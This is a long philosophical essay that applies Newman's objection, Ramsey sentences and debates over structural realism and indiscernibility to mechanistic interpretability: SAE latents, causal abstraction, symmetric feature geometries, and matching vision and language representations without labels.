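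The claim that *having a cosine above 0.3* links the latents in a cycle is true if their directions are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1), each divided by its norm. Each direction then has a cosine of 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the direction opposite. If the four directions are all perpendicular to one another, no two latents are linked and the claim is false. The claim about "some relation" is true in both cases.

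Making the pattern more detailed doesn't avoid the objection. We could add that a second relation links each latent to the one opposite it in the cycle, but such a relation is also guaranteed to exist, because the set of pairs A–C and B–D is one. Newman's objection therefore applies to any claim about abstract structure, however detailed, but not to claims about concrete structure, which specify the relations that hold.

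### Ramsey sentences

Scientific theories also mention things we can observe, and these might seem to give Russell's claim the content it lacks. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that they don't. Like Lewis's argument for Humility, their version of the objection uses a theory's Ramsey sentence, which says "there is something that" in place of the theoretical words but keeps the words for observable things. If we write the theory as Π(O; T), where O stands for the observational words and T for the theoretical ones, its Ramsey sentence is

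∃t Π(O; t)

In the 1960s Grover Maxwell made this the basis of a structural realism in Russell's style. On his account, we can talk about things we never encounter because we describe them by their place in the theory.

Suppose a user can read a chatbot's text but can't look inside the chatbot, and each conversation has its own internal state. The user's theory is that a kind of state called courtesy occurs in exactly the conversations where the prompt contains "please", and that the reply contains "thanks" whenever courtesy occurs. To form the Ramsey sentence, we drop the word "courtesy" and say only that there is *some* kind of internal state that meets both conditions.

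The theory implies that every prompt with "please" gets a reply with "thanks". If every such prompt does, the Ramsey sentence must also be true, because we can collect the internal states from all the conversations with "please" into one set and count them as a kind. Yet the original theory might be false, since the chatbot might have one mechanism for polite questions, an unrelated one for polite commands, and no state of courtesy.

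Demopoulos and Friedman proved that if a theory is consistent and all its observable consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, as long as there are the right number of things. They concluded that on Russell's view "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", meaning questions about how many things there are. Theories that make the same predictions would all be equally true, even if they disagree completely about what lies behind the observations, which is an odd position for a realist to hold.

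According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall and Elie Zahar (2001) accept that a Ramsey sentence has only empirical content but maintain that this content is rich enough for a form of realism. Most other defenders try to show that structural claims have more than empirical content.

### A relation we already know

Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial". Votsis points out that critics often quote this admission but omit what follows, where Russell says he had never really meant that we know nothing but structure. Russell took perceptions to be continuous in space and time with their causes, so a perception could be "co-punctual" with an event that nobody perceives, meaning roughly that the two overlap at one place and time. We can perceive co-punctuality between our own perceptions, so we know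 more about this relation than its form. Russell was still defending structuralism twenty years later in *Human Knowledge*.

Russell told Newman that he hadn't yet worked out how much this one relation would save. The four latents suggest it would not save much. Suppose cosine is the only relation we can name, and we claim that some relation links the latents in a cycle and holds only between latents with a cosine above 0.3. This claim is no longer trivial, since it is false if the directions are perpendicular. But it is true exactly when the pairs with a cosine above 0.3 include such a cycle, so the unnamed relation adds nothing to what we could already say about cosines. By the same reasoning, if co-punctuality were the only relation we could name, we would learn only how events overlap in space and time from everything physicists say about charge.

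Votsis asks whether Russell's assumption makes structural realism impure by committing it to knowledge of more than structure. One could answer that it doesn't, because any theory of knowledge needs some assumptions that we don't know to be true, or that it does, because we shouldn't assume more than we claim to know. Votsis leaves the question open.

*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) gives a similar reply for neural networks. The paper compares language models' representations of words with brain scans of people responding to language, and finds a strong similarity. It argues that Newman's objection applies only to someone who posits that some relation exists, whereas here the relation is the same on both sides. Newman himself had proposed this remedy. It works if a measure of similarity counts as the same relation whether we apply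 it to brain scans or to activation vectors. A stricter critic could say that the two cases share only a formula, as gravity and electrical force do.

### Mixed predicates and natural relations

Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi (2006) question whether a Ramsey sentence has to drop every word that applies to unobservable things. Mixed predicates, such as "extended", apply to both observable and unobservable things, and we already understand them. If we keep them in the Ramsey sentence, an arbitrary set may no longer make it true.

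For example, we could add to the theory of the chatbot that courtesy occurs before the first word of the reply. "Before" is a mixed predicate, since it applies to words on a screen as well as to internal states. If we keep "before" in the Ramsey sentence, the sentence is false of a chatbot that has no internal states until it starts to reply, however many it has afterwards.

Demopoulos answered in 2011 that a Ramsey sentence with its mixed predicates intact is still true provided that the original theory is satisfied. He concluded that its content is only the theory's claims about observations, plus a claim about number. This seems too strong for the chatbot, where the sentence can be false because of the timing of states that the user never sees. Demopoulos would be right if we could reinterpret "before" whenever it applies to internal states, but that would change the word's meaning. The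 example does support a weaker version of his point, because only "before" gives the Ramsey sentence any content beyond the user's observations, and "courtesy" adds none.

Melia and Saatsi also suggest that we consider only relations that are natural or causally significant. Having the same charge is presumably natural, while being one of four arbitrary pairs is not. Set theory doesn't guarantee that any *natural* relation links our latents in a cycle, so the claim that one does could be false.

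Demopoulos makes two objections to restricting Ramsey sentences to natural relations. The first is that theories can make significant claims about relations that aren't natural. For example, nothing in a network makes a cosine of 0.3 special, yet we learn something about the latents if the relation "has a cosine above 0.3" forms a cycle. The second is that a theory can be informative whether or not we believe in "real" or "natural" relations, so the restricted Ramsey sentence would still differ in content from the theory it came from. I think these objections show that the restriction is a poor account of what theories mean. It still blocks Newman's argument, but it requires us to claim that we know something about the unknown relation besides its form.

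### Relations that are more than sets

Ontic structural realists reject the second step of Newman's argument, which treats a relation as just a set of pairs. Ladyman argued in 1998, and again with Don Ross in 2007, that Newman's problem doesn't arise if structure is modal. On this view, a relation such as "removing latent A weakens latent B" implies something about cases where nobody removes A, which a list of pairs does not.

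This describes the relations that scientists study much better than set theory does, but saying that relations are not sets isn't enough. The rule that links latents whose numbers differ by 1 or 3 is not a mere list either, and it still forms a cycle. Ontic structural realists need a reason to exclude it, presumably that nothing in the network depends on how we number the latents. This is close to Melia and Saatsi's restriction to causally significant relations. Ontic structural realists can accept such a restriction more easily, though, because they think that the world consists of relations and so have no reason to say that we know only the form of those relations.

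### The same objection about experience

Researchers in the Qualia Structure paradigm study conscious experiences through their relations to one another. They ask people how similar various colours look, using 93 colours in one study, and describe the experience of red by its place in the resulting pattern. Supporters appeal to the Yoneda lemma from category theory, according to which an object's relations to all the other objects in its category determine it up to isomorphism. The lemma alone does not answer Newman's objection, because mathematicians specify the relations in a category before they apply the lemma.

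Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, accept that Newman's objection threatens any view on which experiences differ only in their mutual relations. They respond with integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects inside the system that has it. On this theory, red has its own internal structure, which explains why red looks more like orange than like blue. The relations between experiences are therefore grounded in the intrinsic structure of the experiences, so we can't replace them with arbitrary sets of pairs.

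For colours, this ground is still hypothetical. Hendren and colleagues call the proposed structure of a colour a placeholder, because people can't break redness down by introspection and nobody has yet derived its structure from the brain. This internal structure also consists of relations, so Newman's objection would apply again if the theory specified only their form, but the theory says that they are causal. We could block the objection more simply by naming the relation between the experiences, which is how similar they look to someone. The claim that red looks like orange then has content without an intrinsic ground, although such a ground might explain why the claim is true.

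An intrinsic ground is also harder to find for most features. A single direction has no parts, so it has no internal structure that could explain its angles to other directions. GPT-2's loop for the days of the week has parts, but it is a loop because of the distances between its seven points, and those distances are also relations we can name.

### What the weights settle

A researcher who can read the network's weights knows which directions and relations a claim is about, whereas the user of the chatbot had to posit an unspecified internal state. The claim that a particular direction is active in every conversation containing "please" could be false of a network with the same number of latents. Newman's objection therefore doesn't apply to the kind of relational profile that researchers measure.

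The word "some" also matters in claims about which algorithm a network uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes an account based on causal abstraction. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if there is some mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables under which interventions match. That is, if we change a variable in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the network, both must give the same result.

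They illustrate this with a task in which the input is two pairs of items, and the answer is 1 if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm is:

- B₁ = 1 if the first pair matches, and 0 otherwise
- B₂ = 1 if the second pair matches, and 0 otherwise
- C = 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise

A different circuit computes the final answer directly from all four items, stores it in D₂ and copies it to the output. It also records in D₁ whether the first pair matches, but nothing later in the circuit uses D₁. We can still find the algorithm in this circuit by recoding its states. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 when they differ.

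Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't. Then D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so the recoded B₂ is 0, which is correct. If we change B₁ to 0 in the algorithm, B₁ and B₂ become equal and the answer changes to 1. To make the corresponding change in the circuit, we must set D₁ to 0 and keep the recoded B₂ at 0, which requires setting D₂ to 1. The circuit's answer then also changes to 1, matching the algorithm perfectly, but only because "changing B₁" now includes overwriting the stored answer.

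### Every network and every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom is nearly unlimited. Their theorem covers any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
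- The network is large enough for the steps of the algorithm to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task that the algorithm solves.

If we may then recode each layer by any one-to-one mapping, however complicated, some recoding makes the network implement the algorithm. The recoding can work like a lookup table. Every input produces distinct activations, so the table can assign to them whatever values the algorithm's variables have on that input. The table can also map each altered set of values to an activation vector that gives the answer the algorithm requires, because every output is reachable.

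Geiger and colleagues compare this theorem with older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that, on naive accounts of computation, it is trivially easy for a physical system to implement a program. David Chalmers answered them by requiring that the causal relations among a system's parts match those in the program. The theorem shows that this causal requirement isn't enough if we can choose the parts freely.

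The theorem is close to a result by Demopoulos and Friedman, who showed that a Ramsey sentence is true if the theory's observable consequences are true and there are the right number of things. Here, the network implements the algorithm if it gives the right outputs and, roughly, has enough room. Implementation requires only that some suitable mapping exists, just as a Ramsey sentence requires only that some suitable relation exists.

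Sutter and colleagues found that the problem arises in practice. They trained mappings on Pythia language models, using sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". Under complex nonlinear mappings, even models with random weights, which can't do the task, matched a simple algorithm perfectly. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Presumably the mapping itself had learned to solve it.

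A mapping may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that starts by copying the first item, using a small network trained on the task with two pairs. None of their mappings did much better than 50 per cent, and they think the mappings were too small for this algorithm.

### Linear mappings

We can try to give claims about structure more content by allowing only linear mappings, as most researchers do. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear mappings did well only as the model learned the task, while complex nonlinear ones did well from the start. But a linear mapping will miss any features that are stored nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The restriction adds an assumption about how networks store information, and this assumption is still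 about relations, since it concerns how activations vary with the input and how later layers use them.

Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which one direction encodes whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine, and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose "the man" gives the activation (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), and the network produces a plural verb only when the second coordinate is positive. Both subjects correctly get singular verbs.

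Suppose we replace the activation for "the man" along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with the component from "the woman", leaving the rest unchanged. This adds 1 to both coordinates and gives (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap turns (1, −0.5) into (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. The network therefore passes the test for an algorithm in which feminine subjects take plural verbs, although it never follows that rule. A rotation, which is more restricted than a general linear mapping, is enough to produce this result.

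Using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such "parasite features" in real language models. One appeared to be the step of carrying a 1 when Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. Deleting the two dimensions involved reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so it seems to depend on them very little. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deletion, but the geometry also suggested that the model made little use of the feature. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could line up for a real feature, the agreement of a verb with a singular or plural subject. These checks test whether the network's ordinary computation connects the two directions, and that connection is a further relation rather than a hidden nature.

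### Keeping the parts separate

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study a different restriction. They consider mappings in which each concept has its own block of coordinates, and ask which recodings preserve every such mapping. We may recode each block internally in any invertible way, and move coordinates around as long as we keep track of which block they belong to. Any other recoding breaks at least one such mapping, though it may preserve others.

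Their simplest example has two coordinates, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. We keep X₂ but replace X₁ with a new coordinate that is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ. Setting X₁ to 0 then means copying X₂ into the new coordinate, so a simple intervention on one part now depends on another part. Similarly, in the circuit for the two pairs, the recoded B₂ depended on both D₁ and D₂. That recoding is not allowed if each of the algorithm's variables must have its own part of the circuit.

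We can apply this restriction only if we know which coordinates belong together. The axes of a residual stream are arbitrary, so researchers can't work this out from the individual coordinates. They have to identify the blocks by other relations, such as which directions tend to be active together or which ones later layers read as a group.

### Natural mappings and new inputs

Geiger and colleagues consider two stronger restrictions. The first requires the mapping to be natural in some deep metaphysical sense, as Melia and Saatsi require of relations. The second requires the parts of the network to represent what the algorithm's variables represent, on a theory of representation that doesn't depend only on the parts' causal role. Both would exclude the lookup table, but both go beyond the idea that causal explanation is about control and about what would happen if things were different.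 The recoding of the circuit fully meets that standard, because it specifies exactly how to produce each change in the output. The restriction on representation is the most likely of all these restrictions to bring in more than the network's structure, but that depends on whether representing something is itself a relation.

They prefer to accept that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, and to deny that every implementation explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict how the network will behave on new inputs and after further training. If a child uses the algorithm above to solve the task with shapes and faces, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too, since only the items have changed. A mapping in the 2025 experiments failed this test. Sutter and colleagues trained it on sentences with one set of names, and it no longer worked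 well on sentences with different names.

The test is only useful if researchers fix the mapping before they look at the new inputs. If they can choose again afterwards, the theorem guarantees that some other mapping will fit both the old and new inputs. They also have to decide which new inputs count as the same task, which depends partly on what they want to explain. But a mapping that passes has content in the way "cosine above 0.3" does, because we know which relation it refers to, and it could still fail on the next input.

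## Whether two features could share one relational profile

Knowing which relations a claim is about answers Newman's objection, but it may not let us tell one feature from another. If a feature is nothing more than its relational profile, as an ontic structural realist would say, then two features with the same profile are one feature. A network with two different features that share a profile would be a counterexample to this view. Whether a network can have two such features depends on its symmetries.

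### Descriptions without names

An automorphism of a structure is a reshuffling of its items that leaves every relation as it was. Suppose features A and B suppress each other, A strengthens C, B strengthens D, and there are no other relations among the four. Exchanging only A and B isn't an automorphism, because A strengthens C and B doesn't. But if we also exchange C and D, every relation stays the same.

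We cannot tell A from B by the features they strengthen, because those features, C and D, differ only in their links to A and B. Without using names, we can say that A strengthens a feature that strengthens nothing, but the same is true of B.

Caulton and Butterfield (2011), in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics*, prove a general version of this point. They consider descriptions that can contain words such as "some" and "every" but no names. In a finite structure, two items fit exactly the same descriptions if and only if some automorphism moves one to the other. The proof has two halves:

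- Suppose an automorphism moves A to B. It preserves the basic relations, and we build every description from these by adding words such as "not", "and" and "some". None of these additions can produce a description that fits A but not B.
- Suppose A and B fit the same descriptions. List every relation that holds or fails to hold in the structure, say how many items there are, and replace every name except A's with "something". The result is the most detailed possible description of A, and it also fits B. We can therefore put B in A's place and find items for all the other places, which gives us an automorphism that moves A to B.

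Relations single out an item only if no automorphism maps it to another item. In a finite structure, such as an SAE's dictionary, this condition is also sufficient.

Whether two features could share one relational profile depends on which relations we count. Button (2006), in *Realistic structuralism’s identity crisis*, gives the example of the integers with addition as the only operation. Reversing every sign turns 2 + 3 = 5 into −2 + −3 = −5, which is also true, so no description distinguishes 5 from −5. If we count multiplication too, reversing the signs turns 2 × 3 = 6 into −2 × −3 = −6, which is false. Sign reversal is then no longer a symmetry, and every integer has its own description.

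### The numbers i and −i

Both i and −i are square roots of −1. If we replace i with −i everywhere (conjugation), every true equation stays true. For example, (2 + 3i)(1 − i) = 5 + i becomes (2 − 3i)(1 + i) = 5 − i. Conjugation is therefore an automorphism of the complex numbers, and i and −i satisfy the same algebraic conditions. No algebraic rule can make i the larger of the two, because under conjugation the same rule would make −i larger than i.

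This is a problem for mathematical structuralism, the view that mathematics is the study of structures. Stewart Shapiro, one of its main defenders, wrote in 1997 that there is nothing more to numbers in themselves than their relations to one another. John Burgess and Jukka Keränen soon raised an objection, which Ketland (2006), in *Structuralism and the identity of indiscernibles*, puts roughly as follows:

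1. If a number is only a place in a structure, its role in the structure makes it the number it is.
2. Two numbers with the same role are therefore the same number.
3. An automorphism moves i to −i, so they have the same role.
4. Therefore i = −i.

The conclusion is absurd, because i = −i implies i = 0, and the square of 0 isn't −1. Wigglesworth (2018) notes that the problem affects several versions of structuralism besides Shapiro's.

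In reply, Shapiro accepts in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism* that whatever is true of i is true of −i, but denies that they need anything to make them different. Mathematicians take it for granted that −1 has two square roots. Shapiro suggests that "i" works like the letter in a proof that begins "let x be one of the roots". We can then reason about x without saying which root it is.

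### Weak discernibility

James Ladyman replied in 2005 that relations do show that i and −i are different. Adding i to −i gives 0, but adding i to itself gives 2i. The relation "is a non-zero number that adds up to zero with" therefore holds between i and −i but not between either of them and itself, which would be impossible if they were the same number. Philosophers call two things weakly discernible if some relation holds between them but not between either of them and itself.

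Ladyman took the idea from Simon Saunders, who had applied it to physics. Two electrons can be in a state where no description distinguishes them, yet each has the opposite spin to the other and not to itself. A simpler example is Max Black's pair of identical spheres a mile apart in otherwise empty space. Each is a mile from the other and not from itself, so there are two spheres, even though everything true of one is true of the other.

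Weak discernibility isn't enough to identify which object is which. Caulton and Butterfield call an object an "individual" only if it differs from every other object in some description. By this definition, i and −i are two objects, but neither is an individual.

Critics doubt that the relation explains why there are two things. Caulton and Butterfield point out that if space curved back on itself, a single sphere could be a mile from itself. We may therefore have to know that there are two spheres before we can say that neither is a mile from itself. Ketland makes a similar complaint about i and −i. Saying that two numbers add up to zero requires an equals sign, which already assumes that we understand what it is for numbers to be the same or different.

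Weak discernibility can also fail. Ketland describes a structure with two items in which every relation we can define that holds between the two items also holds between an item and itself. By Ladyman's principle, this structure would have only one item.

### Two nodes and no edge

Ladyman later changed his reply. In *Criteria of Identity and Structuralist Ontology* (2007), Leitgeb and Ladyman consider graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges between some of them. If a graph has two nodes and one edge, the nodes are weakly discernible, because the edge joins each node to the other and not to itself. Removing the edge leaves two nodes with no relation to distinguish them. Mathematicians still count this as a graph with two nodes. Of the 156 different graphs they count with six nodes, 11 have at least two nodes without edges. Leitgeb and Ladyman conclude that the number of nodes is part of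 a graph's structure and needs no further explanation.

Button had already objected to this kind of view. He argued that if no property or relation distinguishes two things, it is unclear how we could know that there are two rather than one or three, and that such things would be unlike any familiar objects. He proposed that structuralists treat such graphs as a way of talking about other structures, whose places they can tell apart. Leitgeb and Ladyman answer that we know the graph has two nodes because we specified it that way, and that mathematical objects needn't resemble familiar ones. Leitgeb has since developed a theory of unlabeled graphs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* describes as well suited to the identity problem.

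Their answer is convincing for graphs, which mathematicians can specify as they like. Features are different because researchers have to discover how many there are. Suppose two SAE latents have the same direction d and always fire with the same strength h, so together they contribute 2hd. Their cosines and firing patterns are the same, and removing either one lowers the contribution to hd. Removing both lowers it to zero, but removing one latent "and itself" leaves hd. The latents are therefore weakly discernible. We already knew there were two latents, because they have separate entries in the SAE's weights.

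But it doesn't follow that there are two features, because a single latent with direction d and strength 2h would make the same contribution on every input. Here the principle that one profile means one feature sensibly implies that the SAE has stored the same feature twice.

### Properties with matching causal roles

A similar debate concerns properties in general. In 2001 John Hawthorne discussed causal structuralism, the view that a property's causal role makes it the property it is. The same view appears in Esfeld's reply to Lewis. But two properties might have matching roles. Suppose the only law about properties P and Q is that anything with both of them glows. We can exchange P and Q without changing the law, so their roles are the same. Yet there must be two properties, because a thing with only P doesn't glow. P and Q are like i and −i. Caulton and Butterfield note that we can use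 the same theorem here if we treat properties as the items in the structure.

In 2007, Alexander Bird defended a version of causal structuralism against the charge that it is circular. If P is whatever causes Q, and Q is whatever P causes, the definitions don't seem to establish what either property is. Bird answered with asymmetric graphs, which have no automorphism except the one that leaves every node in place. Each node in such a graph has a unique position, even though we describe every node by its links to the others.

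If the links have no direction, the smallest asymmetric graphs with more than one node have six nodes. For example, link A, B and C to one another, link A to D, link B to E, and link E to F:

- C is the only member of the triangle with no other links.
- A is the member of the triangle with a neighbour that has no other links.
- B is the remaining member of the triangle.
- D is A's neighbour outside the triangle.
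- E is B's neighbour outside the triangle.
- F is E's other neighbour.

Bird's argument shows that circular descriptions can single things out, but not that the causal relations in our world are asymmetric. Large structures are much more likely to be asymmetric than small ones. Only 8 of the 156 graphs with six nodes are asymmetric, compared with about two-thirds of those with ten. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that the proportion approaches 100 per cent as the number of nodes grows. The features of a large network therefore probably have unique profiles, although training doesn't produce structures at random and could favour symmetrical ones.

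### Five features in a pentagon

Training did favour a symmetrical structure in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where the pentagon was regular when all five features were equally important and each was present 5 per cent of the time. If we number the features in order around the pentagon, their cosines are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
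| 2 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| 4 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 |
| 5 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |

Each feature has a cosine of 0.309 with the two features 72 degrees away and −0.809 with the two features 144 degrees away. Ten of the 120 permutations of the five features are automorphisms, meaning that they leave this table of cosines unchanged. Five are rotations, including the one that moves nothing. The other five are reflections, such as the one that keeps feature 1 in place and swaps 2 with 5 and 3 with 4. Swapping only features 1 and 2 isn't an automorphism, because it would separate feature 2 from its neighbour, feature 3.

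A rotation can move any feature to the place of any other, so we can't tell the five apart by their geometry. We can still tell that there are five, since a feature's cosine with itself is 1, not 0.309 or −0.809. If we could identify feature 1 in some other way, we still couldn't tell 2 from 5 or 3 from 4, because a reflection swaps each pair while leaving 1 in place. Identifying any two features would be enough to identify all five.

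An epistemic structural realist might say that the five features must differ in their hidden natures, because their relations are the same. But any direction, taken alone, is a duplicate of any other, so the only hidden difference could be bare identity, the fact that each is one particular direction and not another. Elhage and colleagues rotate and flip their networks' solutions before comparing them, which makes sense only if such differences don't matter.

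### Unequal frequencies

The features in the pentagon are also equally common. If feature 1 were present more often than the rest, we could describe it as the most frequent feature, and no automorphism that preserves frequencies could move it. The reflection that keeps feature 1 in place would still exchange 2 with 5 and 3 with 4. If feature 2 also had a unique frequency, only the automorphism that leaves everything in place would remain, and all five features would have different profiles.

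How often a feature is present also affects the geometry. Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency of one feature and kept the others fixed. The other directions moved away from that feature's direction when it became more common and closer when it became rarer. The angles were then no longer all equal, so a researcher could identify the unusual feature from the table of cosines alone.

When the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, a different arrangement became better than the pentagon. The network gave the rare feature no direction and arranged the other four as two pairs of opposites, like the corners of a square. Making one feature rarer than the rest therefore left the other four in a more symmetrical arrangement, in which each had a cosine of 0 with two others and −1 with the third.

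Relations between features' occurrences don't always break a symmetry. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that occur together, and the networks tended to represent these features at right angles. Suppose four features form a square, where 1 and 2 always occur together, as do 3 and 4. A square has eight symmetries, and four of them preserve these pairs. One exchanges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and another exchanges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Together, the symmetries that preserve the pairs can move any feature to any other's place, so all four features still have the same profile.

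### Which input is which

If the five features are equally common, a researcher can tell them apart only by knowing which input activates each one. Each feature in the toy model has its own input and output. To compute a feature's output, the network adds up the dot products of that feature's direction with the directions of the active features, adds a bias and applies ReLU. If the directions have length 1 and the bias is −0.31, an input of 1 for feature 1 gives 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 at its own output. Its two neighbours get 0.309 − 0.31, which is negative, so ReLU sets their outputs to 0. The other two outputs are also 0. An input of 1 for feature 2 gives 0.69 at feature 2's output and 0 at the rest.

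We can identify feature 1 as the one that responds to input 1 only if we can tell input 1 from input 2. In the toy model, the inputs are random numbers with the same statistics. If we rotate the features and move the inputs and outputs along with them, every relation stays the same, just as it did when we exchanged both A with B and C with D. Adding the inputs to the structure therefore doesn't make it less symmetrical.

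Suppose instead that the inputs indicate whether a text mentions a bridge, a tower, a castle, a river or a road. We can tell these apart without knowing anything about the network, so no automorphism may exchange them, and each feature has its own profile. The geometry is now informative too, because it shows which subjects are neighbours. There are 120 ways to assign the five subjects to the corners of the pentagon, or 12 if we treat assignments related by one of the pentagon's ten symmetries as the same. Bridges and towers are neighbours in six of those 12.

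Charles Parsons suggested a similar solution for mathematics, in which we distinguish the places in a structure by their relations to the things that occupy them. Button objects that if some collection of things can occupy the places of the integers under addition, it can do so in two ways, because we can swap the occupants of each integer and its negative, such as 5 and −5. The five subjects can likewise occupy the corners of an abstract pentagon in ten ways without changing which subjects are neighbours. But a trained network is a concrete structure, so a researcher can run it and find the particular direction that texts about bridges activate. The difficulty returns if we try to match two such networks by their angles alone, because ten matchings would be equally good.

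The five features are therefore a counterexample only to the view that a feature is its place among other features. If the profile includes relations to particular inputs, the features have different profiles, and an ontic structural realist can accept that there are five. The realist must then also accept that something outside the network partly distinguishes them.

Real networks are probably less symmetrical than the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspect the pentagon is partly a peculiarity of their toy model, and they expect features in real networks to differ in importance and frequency. But unequal profiles may not be enough to explain what makes features different. If training stopped early and left the pentagon's angles slightly unequal, each feature could have a unique set of cosines, and so a unique profile, but the differences would have nothing to do with whether a feature represents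 bridges or towers.

### The Yoneda lemma

The Yoneda lemma, which supporters of the Qualia Structure paradigm apply to experiences, may seem to guarantee that a feature's relations are enough to identify it. The lemma is about categories, which consist of objects and maps between them. We can follow one map with another to get a third. In the category of sets, for example, a map from one set to another assigns each member of the first set a member of the second.

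The lemma implies that all the maps into an object, taken together, determine the object up to isomorphism. Suppose that for every object X we can pair the maps from X into A with the maps from X into B, and that the pairing respects composition, so that putting the same map before two partners gives two maps that are also partners. Then A and B are isomorphic. To prove this, we take the partner of A's identity map, which goes from A into B, and the partner of B's identity map, which goes from B into A. Because the pairing respects composition, these two partners undo each other, which makes A and B isomorphic.

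Knowing a set only up to isomorphism doesn't tell us what its members are. The maps into {bridge, tower, castle} match the maps into {1, 2, 3} exactly, so their pattern shows only that the set has three members.

To apply the lemma to features, we would also have to decide what the maps between them are. Cosines can't be the maps, because any two successive maps must determine a third, and two cosines don't. In the pentagon, both steps from feature 1 to feature 2 to feature 3 have a cosine of 0.309, as do both steps from feature 1 to feature 2 and back. But feature 1 has a cosine of −0.809 with feature 3 and a cosine of 1 with itself.

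We could instead treat the whole pentagon as one object in a category of graphs, where a map must send linked nodes to linked nodes. A single node has five maps into the pentagon, one for each corner. However, the lemma also implies that the pattern of maps into an object has exactly the same symmetries as the object itself. The pentagon has ten symmetries, which can turn any of these five maps into any other. The pattern of maps therefore determines that the graph is a pentagon, but not which corner is the feature for bridges.

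## Experiments that match representations by internal relations alone

If a structure has no symmetries, its internal relations single out every item, so we could match it to an exact copy without labels. Two regular pentagons do have symmetries, and their corners can be matched in ten equally good ways. Separately trained networks are never exact copies, so only experiments can show whether their relations agree closely enough to match them. Researchers have tried this with images and words, with colours, and with whole texts. They hide the labels, match the items using information from within each system, and then use the labels to count the correct matches.

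### Three pictures and three words

Suppose a vision model represents pictures of a cat, a dog and an airplane, and a language model represents the same three things by words that we know only as A, B and C. We can't measure the distance from a picture to a word, because the two models have different activation spaces, but we can measure distances within each model:

- Pictures: cat–dog 0.3, cat–airplane 0.9, dog–airplane 0.8
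- Words: A–B 0.9, A–C 0.4, B–C 0.7

There are six ways to pair the pictures with the words. To score a pairing, we compare each distance between two pictures with the distance between their words, square the difference, and add up the three results:

| Cat | Dog | Airplane | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| C | A | B | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06 |
| B | C | A | 0.16 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
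| C | B | A | 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.42 |
| B | A | C | 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.56 |
| A | B | C | 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.62 |

The best guess is that A means "cat", C means "dog" and B means "airplane". Mathematicians call this kind of matching a quadratic assignment problem. It is hard because how well A matches "cat" depends on which of B and C we match with "dog" and which with "airplane". Ten items have 3,628,800 possible pairings, and twenty have more than 2 × 10¹⁸.

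Matching can fail in two ways even with three items. If B were 0.8 from both A and C, the first two pairings would tie, because swapping A and C would be an automorphism, leaving every distance unchanged. If A–B were 0.7 and B–C were 0.9, the best pairing would match the cat to the dog. The airplane is harder to mismatch because it is far from both animals.

### Images and words

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with more than 30 vision models and 27 language models. They matched the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. For each class, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of the photographs and, separately, a language model's embeddings of several phrases naming the class. They then looked for the pairing of image averages with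 text averages that gave the smallest mismatch between the distances within each set.

A random pairing gets one class in ten right on average, and most of the models did better. The best vision model, DINOv2, reached 80 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 100 per cent on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but different photographs. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so it can't have picked up the correspondence with words during training.

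Some of the agreement may come from the photographs rather than from anything the vision models learned. Schnaus and colleagues compared language models with raw pixel values and with untrained vision networks. Agreement was weaker, but it still fell steadily as they shuffled more of the correct pairing. They suggest that photographs of related things often have similar colours, such as the green landscapes behind many animals.

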